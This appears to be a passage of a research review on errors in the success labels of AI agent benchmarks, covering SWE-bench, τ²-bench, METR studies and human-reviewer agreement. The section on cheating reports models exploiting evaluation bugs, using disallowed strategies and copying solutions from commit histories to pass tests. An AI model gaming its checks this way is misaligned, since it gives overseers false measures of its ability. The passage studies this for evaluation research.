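Even a well-designed checker can give a wrong label if the tools the agent calls are faulty. Benchmarks often simulate the software an agent uses, so when the agent calls a tool to cancel a booking, a short program changes a record and returns a message. The checker relies on that record or message, which is accurate evidence only if the tool worked as described.

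Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether tools match their own descriptions. From each tool's description they wrote an "executable contract", a list of conditions specifying what must be true before a call, what the call should change and what it should leave alone. Their checker starts a fresh environment and records its state before and after calling the tool. If the two records violate a condition, a person reads the source code to confirm the defect.

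The main audit covered 34 tools that change something, in four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it simulates | Tools audited |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Electronic health records | 3 |
| τ²-bench | Airline, retail and telecom customer service | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Tool use with possible security attacks | 7 |
| MM-ToolSandbox | Tool use with images and text | 5 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven tool defects and one fault in a benchmark's grading. They chose two of the benchmarks because they already knew of defects there, so these counts don't give a general defect rate. The exception is AgentDojo, where, with later additions, they covered all 25 tools that change something and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. According to one tool's description, a cancelled event would no longer appear in the calendar, but the tools for listing events still returned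 it.

The true number may be higher than five, since the checker missed most of the defects the researchers planted, usually because none of its test calls triggered the fault. All 25 of its flags on planted defects were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases chosen to look like defects, so the confirmation by hand matters.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench. When an agent sends a request to add something to a patient's record, the tool replies that the request was executed successfully, but the record doesn't change. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, though nothing the agent reads mentions it. Of the 300 tasks, 150 ask for such an addition. The graders judge all 150 additions from the transcript and never check whether they appear in the record, although in 90 of the tasks they also check some live data. Published success rates on these tasks range from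 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. These rates measure whether the agent sent the right request, which may be a fair test of the agent but isn't evidence that the task was completed.

In τ²-bench, the description of a tool that adds mobile data says that the phone line must be active. That check was disabled in the code, so the tool also adds data to suspended lines and bills the customer for it. To test the effect on labels, the researchers took 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution uses the tool. They changed each solution to suspend the line, add the data and then reactivate the line. The official checker passed all 1,120 changed solutions, but failed them all after the tool was repaired.

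The experiment shows only that the checker would reward an agent that mistakenly added data to a suspended line. It does not show that 1,120 published labels are wrong, because the researchers built every one of those trajectories. No reference solution for the tasks adds data to a suspended line, and the researchers make no claim about how often real agents do.

Such defects can stay hidden, as in the airline part, where the cancellation tool does not release the seats on the cancelled flight. The reference run uses the same tool, so its final database contains the same error, and comparing it with the agent's database does not reveal the problem.

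### Passes obtained by cheating

An agent may also satisfy the checker in a way that the task forbids. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, without solving any task, because the benchmark does not isolate its grading material from the agent. A script that checks only the result will label such a run a success. Researchers then have to decide whether to keep that label, reverse it or drop the run.

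The decision can greatly affect an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent setup.

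| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same trajectories. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and the last estimate is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

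Discarding the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the runs as failures is reasonable if the question is whether the agent did the task as set, but it may understate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

All three treatments depend on detecting the cheating first and on what the rules count as cheating. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. *SCOUT* tells its judge not to fail an agent for using tools or methods that the instruction never mentioned. Under that rule, the same shortcut could count as a success on one task and a failure on another whose instructions forbid it. A dataset of success labels should therefore include its rule for such cases and a list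 of the affected runs, so that others can recompute the results.

### When the step rater is right and the label is wrong

If the agent in a τ-bench trajectory looks up the wrong booking, invents a reason and refuses the refund, a person rating the steps will mark them down. The label is still a pass because the database is unchanged, so the low ratings count as a mistake when compared with the label. The same happens if the agent adds data to a suspended phone line and the rater knows the policy forbids it.

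A checker that accepts hollow solutions can lead a researcher to choose a careless rater over a careful one. Suppose that 40 of 100 trajectories truly succeeded, and the checker passes those 40 plus 12 hollow ones. A careful rater who judges every trajectory correctly agrees with the checker on 88 of them. A careless rater who looks only at whether the agent ended in the expected state also approves the 12 hollow ones, and so agrees with the checker on all 100.

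## Unit tests as success labels for coding agents

On coding tasks, the rule-based checker is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run code and compare the result with an expected one. Since the tests run the agent's code, an agent can't pass most of them by doing nothing or listing every possible answer. A wrong fix can still pass because tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a correct fix can fail if the tests depend on details of one particular solution.

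### How SWE-bench labels a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a reported problem) and the pull request (a proposed code change) that fixed it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It writes a patch, a set of changes to that code, without seeing the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two groups of tests decide the label. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure there means the agent's patch broke something that used to work. The patch gets a pass label only if it passes every test in both groups.

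The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, but most results are for one of two subsets, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) or SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

A task from the plotting library seaborn shows how a wrong fix can pass unit tests. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The function therefore still crashes when only x has missing values. The patch passes because the original test uses data with missing values in both x and y.

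The opposite error occurs in a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint show variable types in the diagrams it draws. The developers put part of their solution in a new function called get_annotation, and their tests import that function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent writes the same function under another name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagrams. The name therefore determines the success label, even though it would hardly affect a rating of the agent's steps.

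### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a function elsewhere in the project and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured the effect on 877 patches from three agent systems, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They ran every test file in each project, ignoring tests of coding style and tests that fail at random, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed.

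Running more of the existing tests can't reveal a fault that no developer tested for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which has a language model write new tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behavior in question. One of these issues reports an error when saving a figure from the plotting library matplotlib. After the figure is reloaded, its drawing surface is missing under the agent's patch but accessible under the developers' fix, and the issue doesn't specify which is required.

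From these counts, the paper estimates that 11.0% of the passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' success rates by about 6.4 percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and if all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. So most of the uncertainty is about what the issue required, and more testing wouldn't remove it.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested patches from the public leaderboards in a similar way. GPT-4o wrote extra tests for each task, and two of the researchers reviewed every case in which an agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results. They report 176 wrong passes in Lite and 169 in Verified. Each is one agent's patch for one task, so a single weak test can produce many. The new tests caught 170 patches from 23 tasks in Lite and 92 patches from 26 tasks in Verified.

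The other wrong passes come from a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. A script searches the log for each test's name and result, but it misreads entries that run over several lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu and colleagues corrected the lists of tests for more than half the tasks in both subsets, but this changed the labels of only 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, including some that the new tests also caught.

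After both repairs, 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%) changed position. The changes were smaller than these percentages suggest. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent lost seven of its 275 passes and the devlo agent lost three of its 271, which left them tied at 53.6%. The leading agents' scores were so close that a few wrong labels could change their order.

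Boxi Yu, who led the work on UTBoost, later found far more wrong passes with a different method. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5 write extra tests and revise any that depend on details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. They then use program slicing to find lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests never run some of these lines, GPT-5 writes tests that do.

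A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault, so the model also writes mutants, which are wrong versions of the fix that still pass the original tests. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy has to accept commands in a data file regardless of case, including "NO", which marks a missing value. A mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the original tests don't cover. The model adds a test that this mutant fails. If a variant equivalent to the developers' fix fails a test, the model loosens that test.

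The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The rejected patches covered 251 different tasks. The agents had passed about 74% of tasks on average, so their success rates fell by an average of 14.6 points. The first-place agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the average fall was 16.5 points, which suggests that harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

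The four estimates of wrong passes have quite different denominators:

| Method | Passing patches examined | Found wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 877 from three agents | 68 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and manual review | the same 877 | about 96 (estimate) | 11.0% |
| UTBoost's new tests, Verified | 584 on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 | 15.7% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 | 19.8% |

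UTBoost's share covers only tasks already known to have weak tests, so it overstates the rate for Verified as a whole. When Yu and colleagues ran the UTBoost tests on their 11,041 patches, only 105 (1.0%) failed.

Some of the 2,184 patches that SWE-ABS rejects may be correct. The researchers found that their new tests were too closely tied to the developers' fix in 53 tasks, and corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15.2%) and the average fall to 11.2 points. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches by hand, finding faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35, but they sorted the patches by type of error and didn't estimate how many were correct.

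Even the paper's main example is debatable. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches leave out this conversion and fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a reviewer could reasonably blame either the patches or the new test. Wang and colleagues left two-thirds of their cases undecided because the issue was unclear, whereas a test can only pass or fail. This difference may explain part of the gap between 11% and 20%, although the agents also differed.

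These errors are concentrated in particular tasks, which matters for any comparison with step ratings. If a dataset contains 30 attempts at the Django task, that task's weak test may mislabel most of them in the same direction, and collecting more attempts at the task wouldn't average out the error.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problems the engineers found. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

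| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behavior that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

The pylint task has the first fault, and a task from the mathematics library SymPy has the second. The SymPy task's original pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Agents often fix that issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

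OpenAI says the tests reject correct patches in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. The breakdown clearly supports this for the 75 tasks in the first two rows, but less clearly for the other seven, whose faults OpenAI doesn't describe.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. Unfair tests can cause such failures, so they are probably more common in this sample than in the other tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are also faulty. Epoch AI, a research organization, has estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid. It says a looser criterion could put the figure nearer 5%, so part of the difference may come from how strictly each group judged the tasks.

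Faulty environments can also make correct patches fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs network access.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since benchmark faults would explain some of its own models' failures. But the same audit reports evidence that counts against those models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows it remembered this parameter from a later version of Django.

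An agent that remembers the developers' fix can pass a strict test that an equally sensible new solution would fail. Step ratings would predict success poorly on such a task even if the raters made no mistakes, because the outcome would depend on what the model had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, with five software engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

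OpenAI's audit uses "broken" more broadly than the rest of this discussion, where it means that no agent could pass the task. OpenAI includes tasks with strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, or tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The 30% figure therefore includes both tasks that can cause false rejects and tasks that can cause false accepts.

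OpenAI's figures show that agents can pass many of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. The best score on the public set had reached 80.3%, or about 587 passes. Leaving out the 249 broken tasks leaves only 482, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of those passes may be unearned because the tests are weak. Others may come from agents that happened to match a strict test or remembered the original fix.

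On some tasks, an agent can pass the tests only by writing incorrect code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one task comes from the software project flipt, whose developers had mistakenly made the operator IsNotOneOf behave exactly like IsOneOf. They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests. The operator should return true for the number 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], because 3 isn't in the list, but the test requires it to return false.

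VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, a company that produces a competing benchmark, found incorrect verdicts on roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. The similarity to OpenAI's 30%, which counts faulty tasks rather than runs, is probably a coincidence, because a faulty task can still give many correct verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models passed SWE-bench Pro tasks by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

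### Patches that pass but that maintainers would not merge

The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts may reject a patch that passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote the patches, and the newest of the five was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

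METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from. It asked them to review each patch as they would a real pull request, but to ignore missing tests. They had to judge the code without running the project's tests or style checks, though METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's merge rate by 68%, so that the human fixes would score 100%. For example, if maintainers accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

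The two gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap, but this excludes uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. At those limits, the adjusted gap would be about 15 or 29 points, which is substantial in either case. It also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

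The choice of label also affects other measures calculated from the same runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR also found that the maintainers' scores improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. It considers this evidence weak because the result changes when only the leading models are included.

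A success label can be correct even when maintainers wouldn't merge the patch, depending on the main reason given for each rejection. The label is wrong if the patch doesn't solve the issue or breaks other code. But a patch rejected because it is too long or ignores the project's style may still work.

METR charts the split between these reasons but doesn't give the percentages. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher pass rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for not working properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. The 24-point gap includes rejections for poor quality, so it isn't an estimate of how often the tests pass code that doesn't work.

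The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. If every patch rated above 80% counts as a success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Roughly a third of the gap seems to come from patches that maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready. The rest can't all be attributed to code that doesn't work, since a patch with serious quality problems could also get a low rating.

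Researchers should therefore decide what they want step ratings to predict before choosing a label. If an agent copies a long function instead of calling the existing one, the tests would still pass. But a rater who cares about maintainable code would mark this step down, and a maintainer might reject the patch for the same reason.

METR doesn't claim that agents cannot write patches that maintainers would accept. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get feedback and revise their work.

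### Why METR found so few false rejects

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). The apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding of serious faults in 59.4% of its 138 tasks may arise because the two groups looked at different samples and asked different questions.

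OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample either, and they covered only three projects. Django and SymPy, which account for 306 of the 500 tasks in Verified, were not among them. If unfair tests are more common in those projects, METR would have missed most of the problem.

OpenAI also asked whether a task's tests or description were faulty, while METR asked whether a failed patch should be merged. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong, and maintainers might reject a working patch for poor quality. In METR's main sample, maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that passed the tests.

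As a rough calculation, suppose that 16 of METR's 27 issues had unfair tests, about the same share as in OpenAI's sample, and that METR reviewed one failed patch for each of the 16. If half of those patches worked and maintainers accepted 40% of the working ones, they would accept about three. Finding only one accepted patch would not be surprising in such a small sample.

Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, the 95% interval around 3.7% would run from about 0.7% to 18%. Neither study provides the false-reject rate needed for a comparison with step ratings. To measure it, researchers would have to draw failed patches at random from the whole benchmark and ask reviewers only whether the code does what was requested in the issue.

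## Human reviewers as the reference

Human reviewers overlook mistakes and disagree with one another, but researchers usually treat their verdicts as correct when measuring how often checkers err. In METR's study, for example, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

### How reviewers label a trajectory

The six experts in Lù and colleagues' study could open the agent's environment when the screenshots weren't enough. They gave one verdict on the success of each trajectory as a whole.

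*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether desktop agents can recover from an earlier mistake, splits that verdict into a rubric of separate requirements. Its reviewers, ten graduate students in AI, marked every requirement for each trajectory and cited the steps that supported each mark. A trajectory succeeds only if it meets every requirement.

Many datasets have only one reviewer per trajectory. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compared how different groups had evaluated agents on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites. WebVoyager's developers used one reviewer for most tasks and three for a subset of 300. The developers of the agent Agent-E used one reviewer for every task, and Google DeepMind took a majority vote of three for its Project Mariner.

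The developers of another agent, Browser Use, had people check only the runs that an automatic evaluator had marked as failed or unknown. Akkil and colleagues point out that this favors high success rates, because nobody looks for mistakes among the passes. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), researchers also started from automatic verdicts on OSWorld trajectories, but they then inspected every trajectory by hand, which can catch both wrong passes and wrong failures. Still, a reviewer who starts from an existing verdict may be less likely to reach the opposite one than a reviewer who decides from scratch.

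### What discussion to consensus hides

Hu and colleagues had a second person label 30% of the trajectories from three agents, and a third person resolved disagreements between the first two. In the study by Lù and colleagues, the experts discussed their disagreements until they could agree on a clear label.

Discussion among reviewers can correct a plain oversight, such as a screenshot that one person missed. But the finished dataset contains only one verdict per trajectory, so readers cannot tell which trajectories the reviewers argued about. They also cannot tell whether the group found new evidence or one member persuaded the others. A vote or a third reviewer also produces a single label, but the first verdicts are independent, and researchers can report how often they differed.

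Those first verdicts would be useful for testing step ratings. If the ratings disagreed with the labels mainly on trajectories the reviewers had disagreed on, the labels would be a likely cause of the mismatch. Nobody can check this unless the researchers keep and publish the original verdicts.

A "human" label can also depend on a model's output if models help break ties between reviewers. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, a majority vote settled disagreements between the two groups of human reviewers. Two groups that disagree can't form a majority on their own, so the deciding votes presumably came from the two language models that had labeled the same trajectories.

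### How often reviewers agree

The table shows the agreement between human reviewers before any disagreements were resolved. Rosset and colleagues' reviewers gave each verdict twice, before and after seeing a language model's assessment.

| Source | Task type | What reviewers labeled | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Self-hosted websites (WebArena) | Success, for the GPT-4o agent only | 89.3% | not given |
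| Akkil and colleagues | Live websites | Success, by written criteria for each task | 95.9% | not given |
| Hu and colleagues | Long desktop tasks | Success of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| Hu and colleagues | Long desktop tasks | Success of EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| Hu and colleagues | Long desktop tasks | Success of OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Live websites | Outcome, before seeing the model's assessment | 79.6% | 0.57 |
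| Rosset and colleagues | Live websites | Outcome, after seeing it | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Dong and colleagues | Web and desktop tasks | Whether a recorded fail was right, and if not, why | 85.6% | 0.59 |

The 89.3% from Lù and colleagues covers only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, a small part of their collection. A second person labeled no other runs, so there is no comparable figure for the other three agents or the other four benchmarks. The figure from Dong and colleagues is probably lower than it would be for ordinary trajectories, because the 104 cases that both groups reviewed deliberately include every case on which the two language models disagreed.

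The results from Hu and colleagues need some caution. For two of the three agents, the paper reports the same percentage agreement and kappa, after rounding, between people as between people and a language-model judge. Two separate comparisons would be unlikely to match like this by chance, and the paper doesn't explain it.

When most trajectories fail, two reviewers can have high percentage agreement but a modest kappa (κ). Suppose each reviewer passes 10 of 100 trajectories, but they have only five passes in common, so each passes half of the trajectories the other passes. They agree on those five passes and on 85 fails, or 90% of trajectories. Two reviewers who each passed 10% of trajectories at random would agree 82% of the time, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

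If each reviewer instead passes 50 of the 100, and 45 of these are the same, they again agree on 90% of trajectories, but chance agreement is only 50%, so κ is 0.80. The table shows a similar effect, as reviewers agreed more often about OpenCUA-72B than about Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but had a slightly lower κ. This makes κ values hard to compare between datasets with very different success rates.

The missing kappas can be estimated by assuming both reviewers passed the same share of trajectories. The experts put GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena at 42.3%, so the 89.3% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.78. Akkil and colleagues report a success rate of 68.6% for OpenAI's Operator agent. If their 95.9% agreement comes from those runs, κ would be about 0.90.

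One likely reason for this high agreement is that they rewrote the tasks and gave reviewers explicit success criteria for each one, including acceptable variations of the answer. The original WebVoyager has tasks such as "search for the latest preprints about quantum computing". Some reviewers might consider this done once the agent runs the search, while others would expect it to name a preprint in its reply. Another task is to "book" a hotel, though its author only wanted the agent to find one.

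Clear criteria help reviewers apply a definition of success consistently, but that definition may still differ from what a user wants. Akkil and colleagues name a website in each task and fail any agent that completes the task elsewhere. If the task names a recipe site that is down and the agent finds a suitable recipe on another site, two reviewers would easily agree that the agent failed, even though the user might be happy with the recipe.

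Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that both reviewers make. If two people err independently and equally often, 89.3% agreement implies that each is wrong about 6% of the time. But if both tend to overlook the same subtle error, the true error rate is higher.

### Outcome and process labels in CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase, released the dataset CUAVerifierBench in April 2026. It has both an outcome label and a process label for every trajectory. The outcome label depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

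The dataset has two parts. In-house experts labeled 140 trajectories on tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark. Reviewers managed by Browserbase labeled another 106 on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per trajectory. These reviewers first practiced on ten trajectories for which the researchers had already set the correct labels. All the trajectories come from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model from Microsoft, so agreement could be quite different on a stronger agent's runs.

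The process and outcome labels differ most clearly when something outside the agent's control prevents success, as the login wall did in the shopping task. The process can still earn full credit if the agent clearly reports the obstacle. If the agent gets around an obstacle by using another site and delivers a correct result, the outcome counts as a success, whereas *Emergence WebVoyager* applies the opposite rule.

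The guidelines assume that a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an unrequested warranty along with the product. An agent that makes up a fact also fails on outcome.

Process labels come from a rubric. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, and only the criteria that apply are counted:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

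In one example, the user asks the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search and 7 of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, but only 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. The seat-price criterion would not have counted if there had been no direct flights. The score of 10/13, or 0.77, is just below the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues require for a process success, so one more point would have changed the label.

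The rubric is also meant to penalize an agent only once for each mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the person with the longest last name among the members of two boy bands. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup. The annotators for *AgentProcessBench*, by contrast, gave −1 to every later step that depended on an uncorrected mistake. Step ratings made under that rule would match these process labels less well, even if every annotator followed their instructions perfectly.

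Reviewers agreed less about process than about outcome. Before they saw the model's assessment, κ was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for a yes-or-no judgment of process. For process, κ was only 0.36 when the researchers converted the reviewers' rubric scores into labels with the 0.8 threshold. The scores were moderately correlated (0.62), but two reviewers' scores differed by 0.21 on average, which is often large enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

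In tests of step ratings, process labels should cause fewer mismatches than outcome labels, but people apply them less consistently, and the extra label errors could offset some of the benefit.

### Verdicts that changed after reviewers saw a model's reasoning

The Browserbase reviewers first judged each trajectory on their own. Rosset and colleagues then showed them the verdict and scores of the Universal Verifier, a language-model judge built by the same researchers, and asked whether they agreed. The reviewers couldn't see the verifier's scores in the first round, but they used rubric criteria the verifier had generated, so their first verdicts were not entirely independent of it.

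After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the reviewers changed 34 outcome verdicts, or 16.6% of the total. Of these, 31 went from success to failure, and in 33 the reviewer adopted the verifier's position.

This change is larger than it looks from the 16.6% figure, because most of the first verdicts were fails. Going by the published agreement figures, and assuming that the two reviewers of each trajectory passed similar shares, the share of passes fell from about 39% to 25%, so the reviewers withdrew roughly four in ten of the passes they had given. In the final labels, which combine the verdicts on each trajectory, successes fell from 29 to 17 of the 106, based on the error rates in the paper.

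The drop in passes also explains why κ fell from 0.57 to 0.53 even though agreement between the reviewers rose from 79.6% to 82.5%. Because both reviewers gave more fails, the agreement expected by chance rose from about 53% to 63%. This lowered κ more than resolving three disputes in the second round raised it.

The first explanation for the changed verdicts is that the reviewers had missed real errors. One reviewer described several cases to the researchers. In one, a user had asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent set all the right filters and the reviewer passed the run, but the verifier identified a cheaper car visible in the filtered results. In another run, the agent found the list of Brooklyn neighborhood maps it was looking for but never gave it to the user. Anyone can check these errors against the record, and they are clearly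 the agent's.

The Porsche case also shows how such an oversight affects a comparison with step ratings. Nearly all of the agent's steps were sensible and would probably get good ratings, which would match the mistaken pass but not the corrected label.

Alternatively, the reviewers may have deferred to the verifier. The study asked them to agree or disagree with a detailed argument, which some may have found easier to accept than to check. It had no comparison group that looked at the trajectories a second time without the verifier's verdict, so some of the changes might have come from the second look alone. It also didn't test how reviewers respond to a plausible argument for a wrong verdict, which would measure deference directly.

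The direction of the changes doesn't help to choose between these explanations. The verifier had rejected 18 of the 29 trajectories that were successes under the combined first labels, but had accepted only four of the 77 that were failures. A reviewer who deferred to it would therefore have changed mostly passes to fails.

Deference to the verifier can't fully explain the results, however. The verifier still rejected six of the 17 successes that remained after the second round, so the reviewers sometimes kept their own view. The account of the Porsche task also shows that at least one reviewer understood the mistake and could explain it.

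Some of the changes may reflect a stricter standard rather than a missed fact. In a task about UPS pickup locations, the agent found the locations and listed services that UPS commonly offers. The reviewer first gave it credit, then rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed those services. Under the guidelines, a claim without evidence fails even if it is likely to be true. A reviewer who checked only whether the user got correct information might have kept the pass.

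Users of CUAVerifierBench have to choose between its first and later human labels. Rosset and colleagues use the later ones in their main comparison of automatic judges. The verifier's agreement with the human reviewers rises from κ = 0.39 on the first labels to 0.63 on the later ones, entirely because the reviewers changed some of their verdicts. The higher figure is fairer if they were correcting real errors, but to the extent that they deferred to the verifier, it partly measures the verifier's agreement with itself. A third person could settle much of this by judging the 34 changed verdicts without seeing the reviewers' or the verifier's reasoning.

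### Thirty successes re-examined

Rosset and colleagues also checked the human labels in the collection from Lù and colleagues. They randomly sampled 30 trajectories that the original reviewers had labeled successes and in which the agent had stopped by itself. An expert reviewed the actions, reasoning and screenshots and judged eight of the 30 to be failures.

The reported false-positive rate of 0.27 is the share of human pass verdicts that were wrong, not a false-accept rate in the sense used here. With only 30 trajectories, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 44%.

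The paper shows one of the eight. The agent was asked to open the item whose image is a desktop screenshot, and it chose an advertisement for a spring mattress, whose image is a screenshot from a phone. If "desktop" means a desktop computer, the original reviewer made a clear mistake. But someone who read the request as asking for any screenshot could have passed the run in good faith, particularly if nothing on the page fit better.

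Other cases could be due to different definitions of success. Lù and colleagues recorded side effects separately, so an agent that bought the right product but left something else in the cart could still count as successful. Under the guidelines the expert applied, that agent would normally fail. So would one whose answer contained an invented detail, which a reviewer checking only whether the agent achieved the goal might overlook. Rosset and colleagues don't classify the eight reversals by cause, so we don't know what share would count as errors under the original definition.

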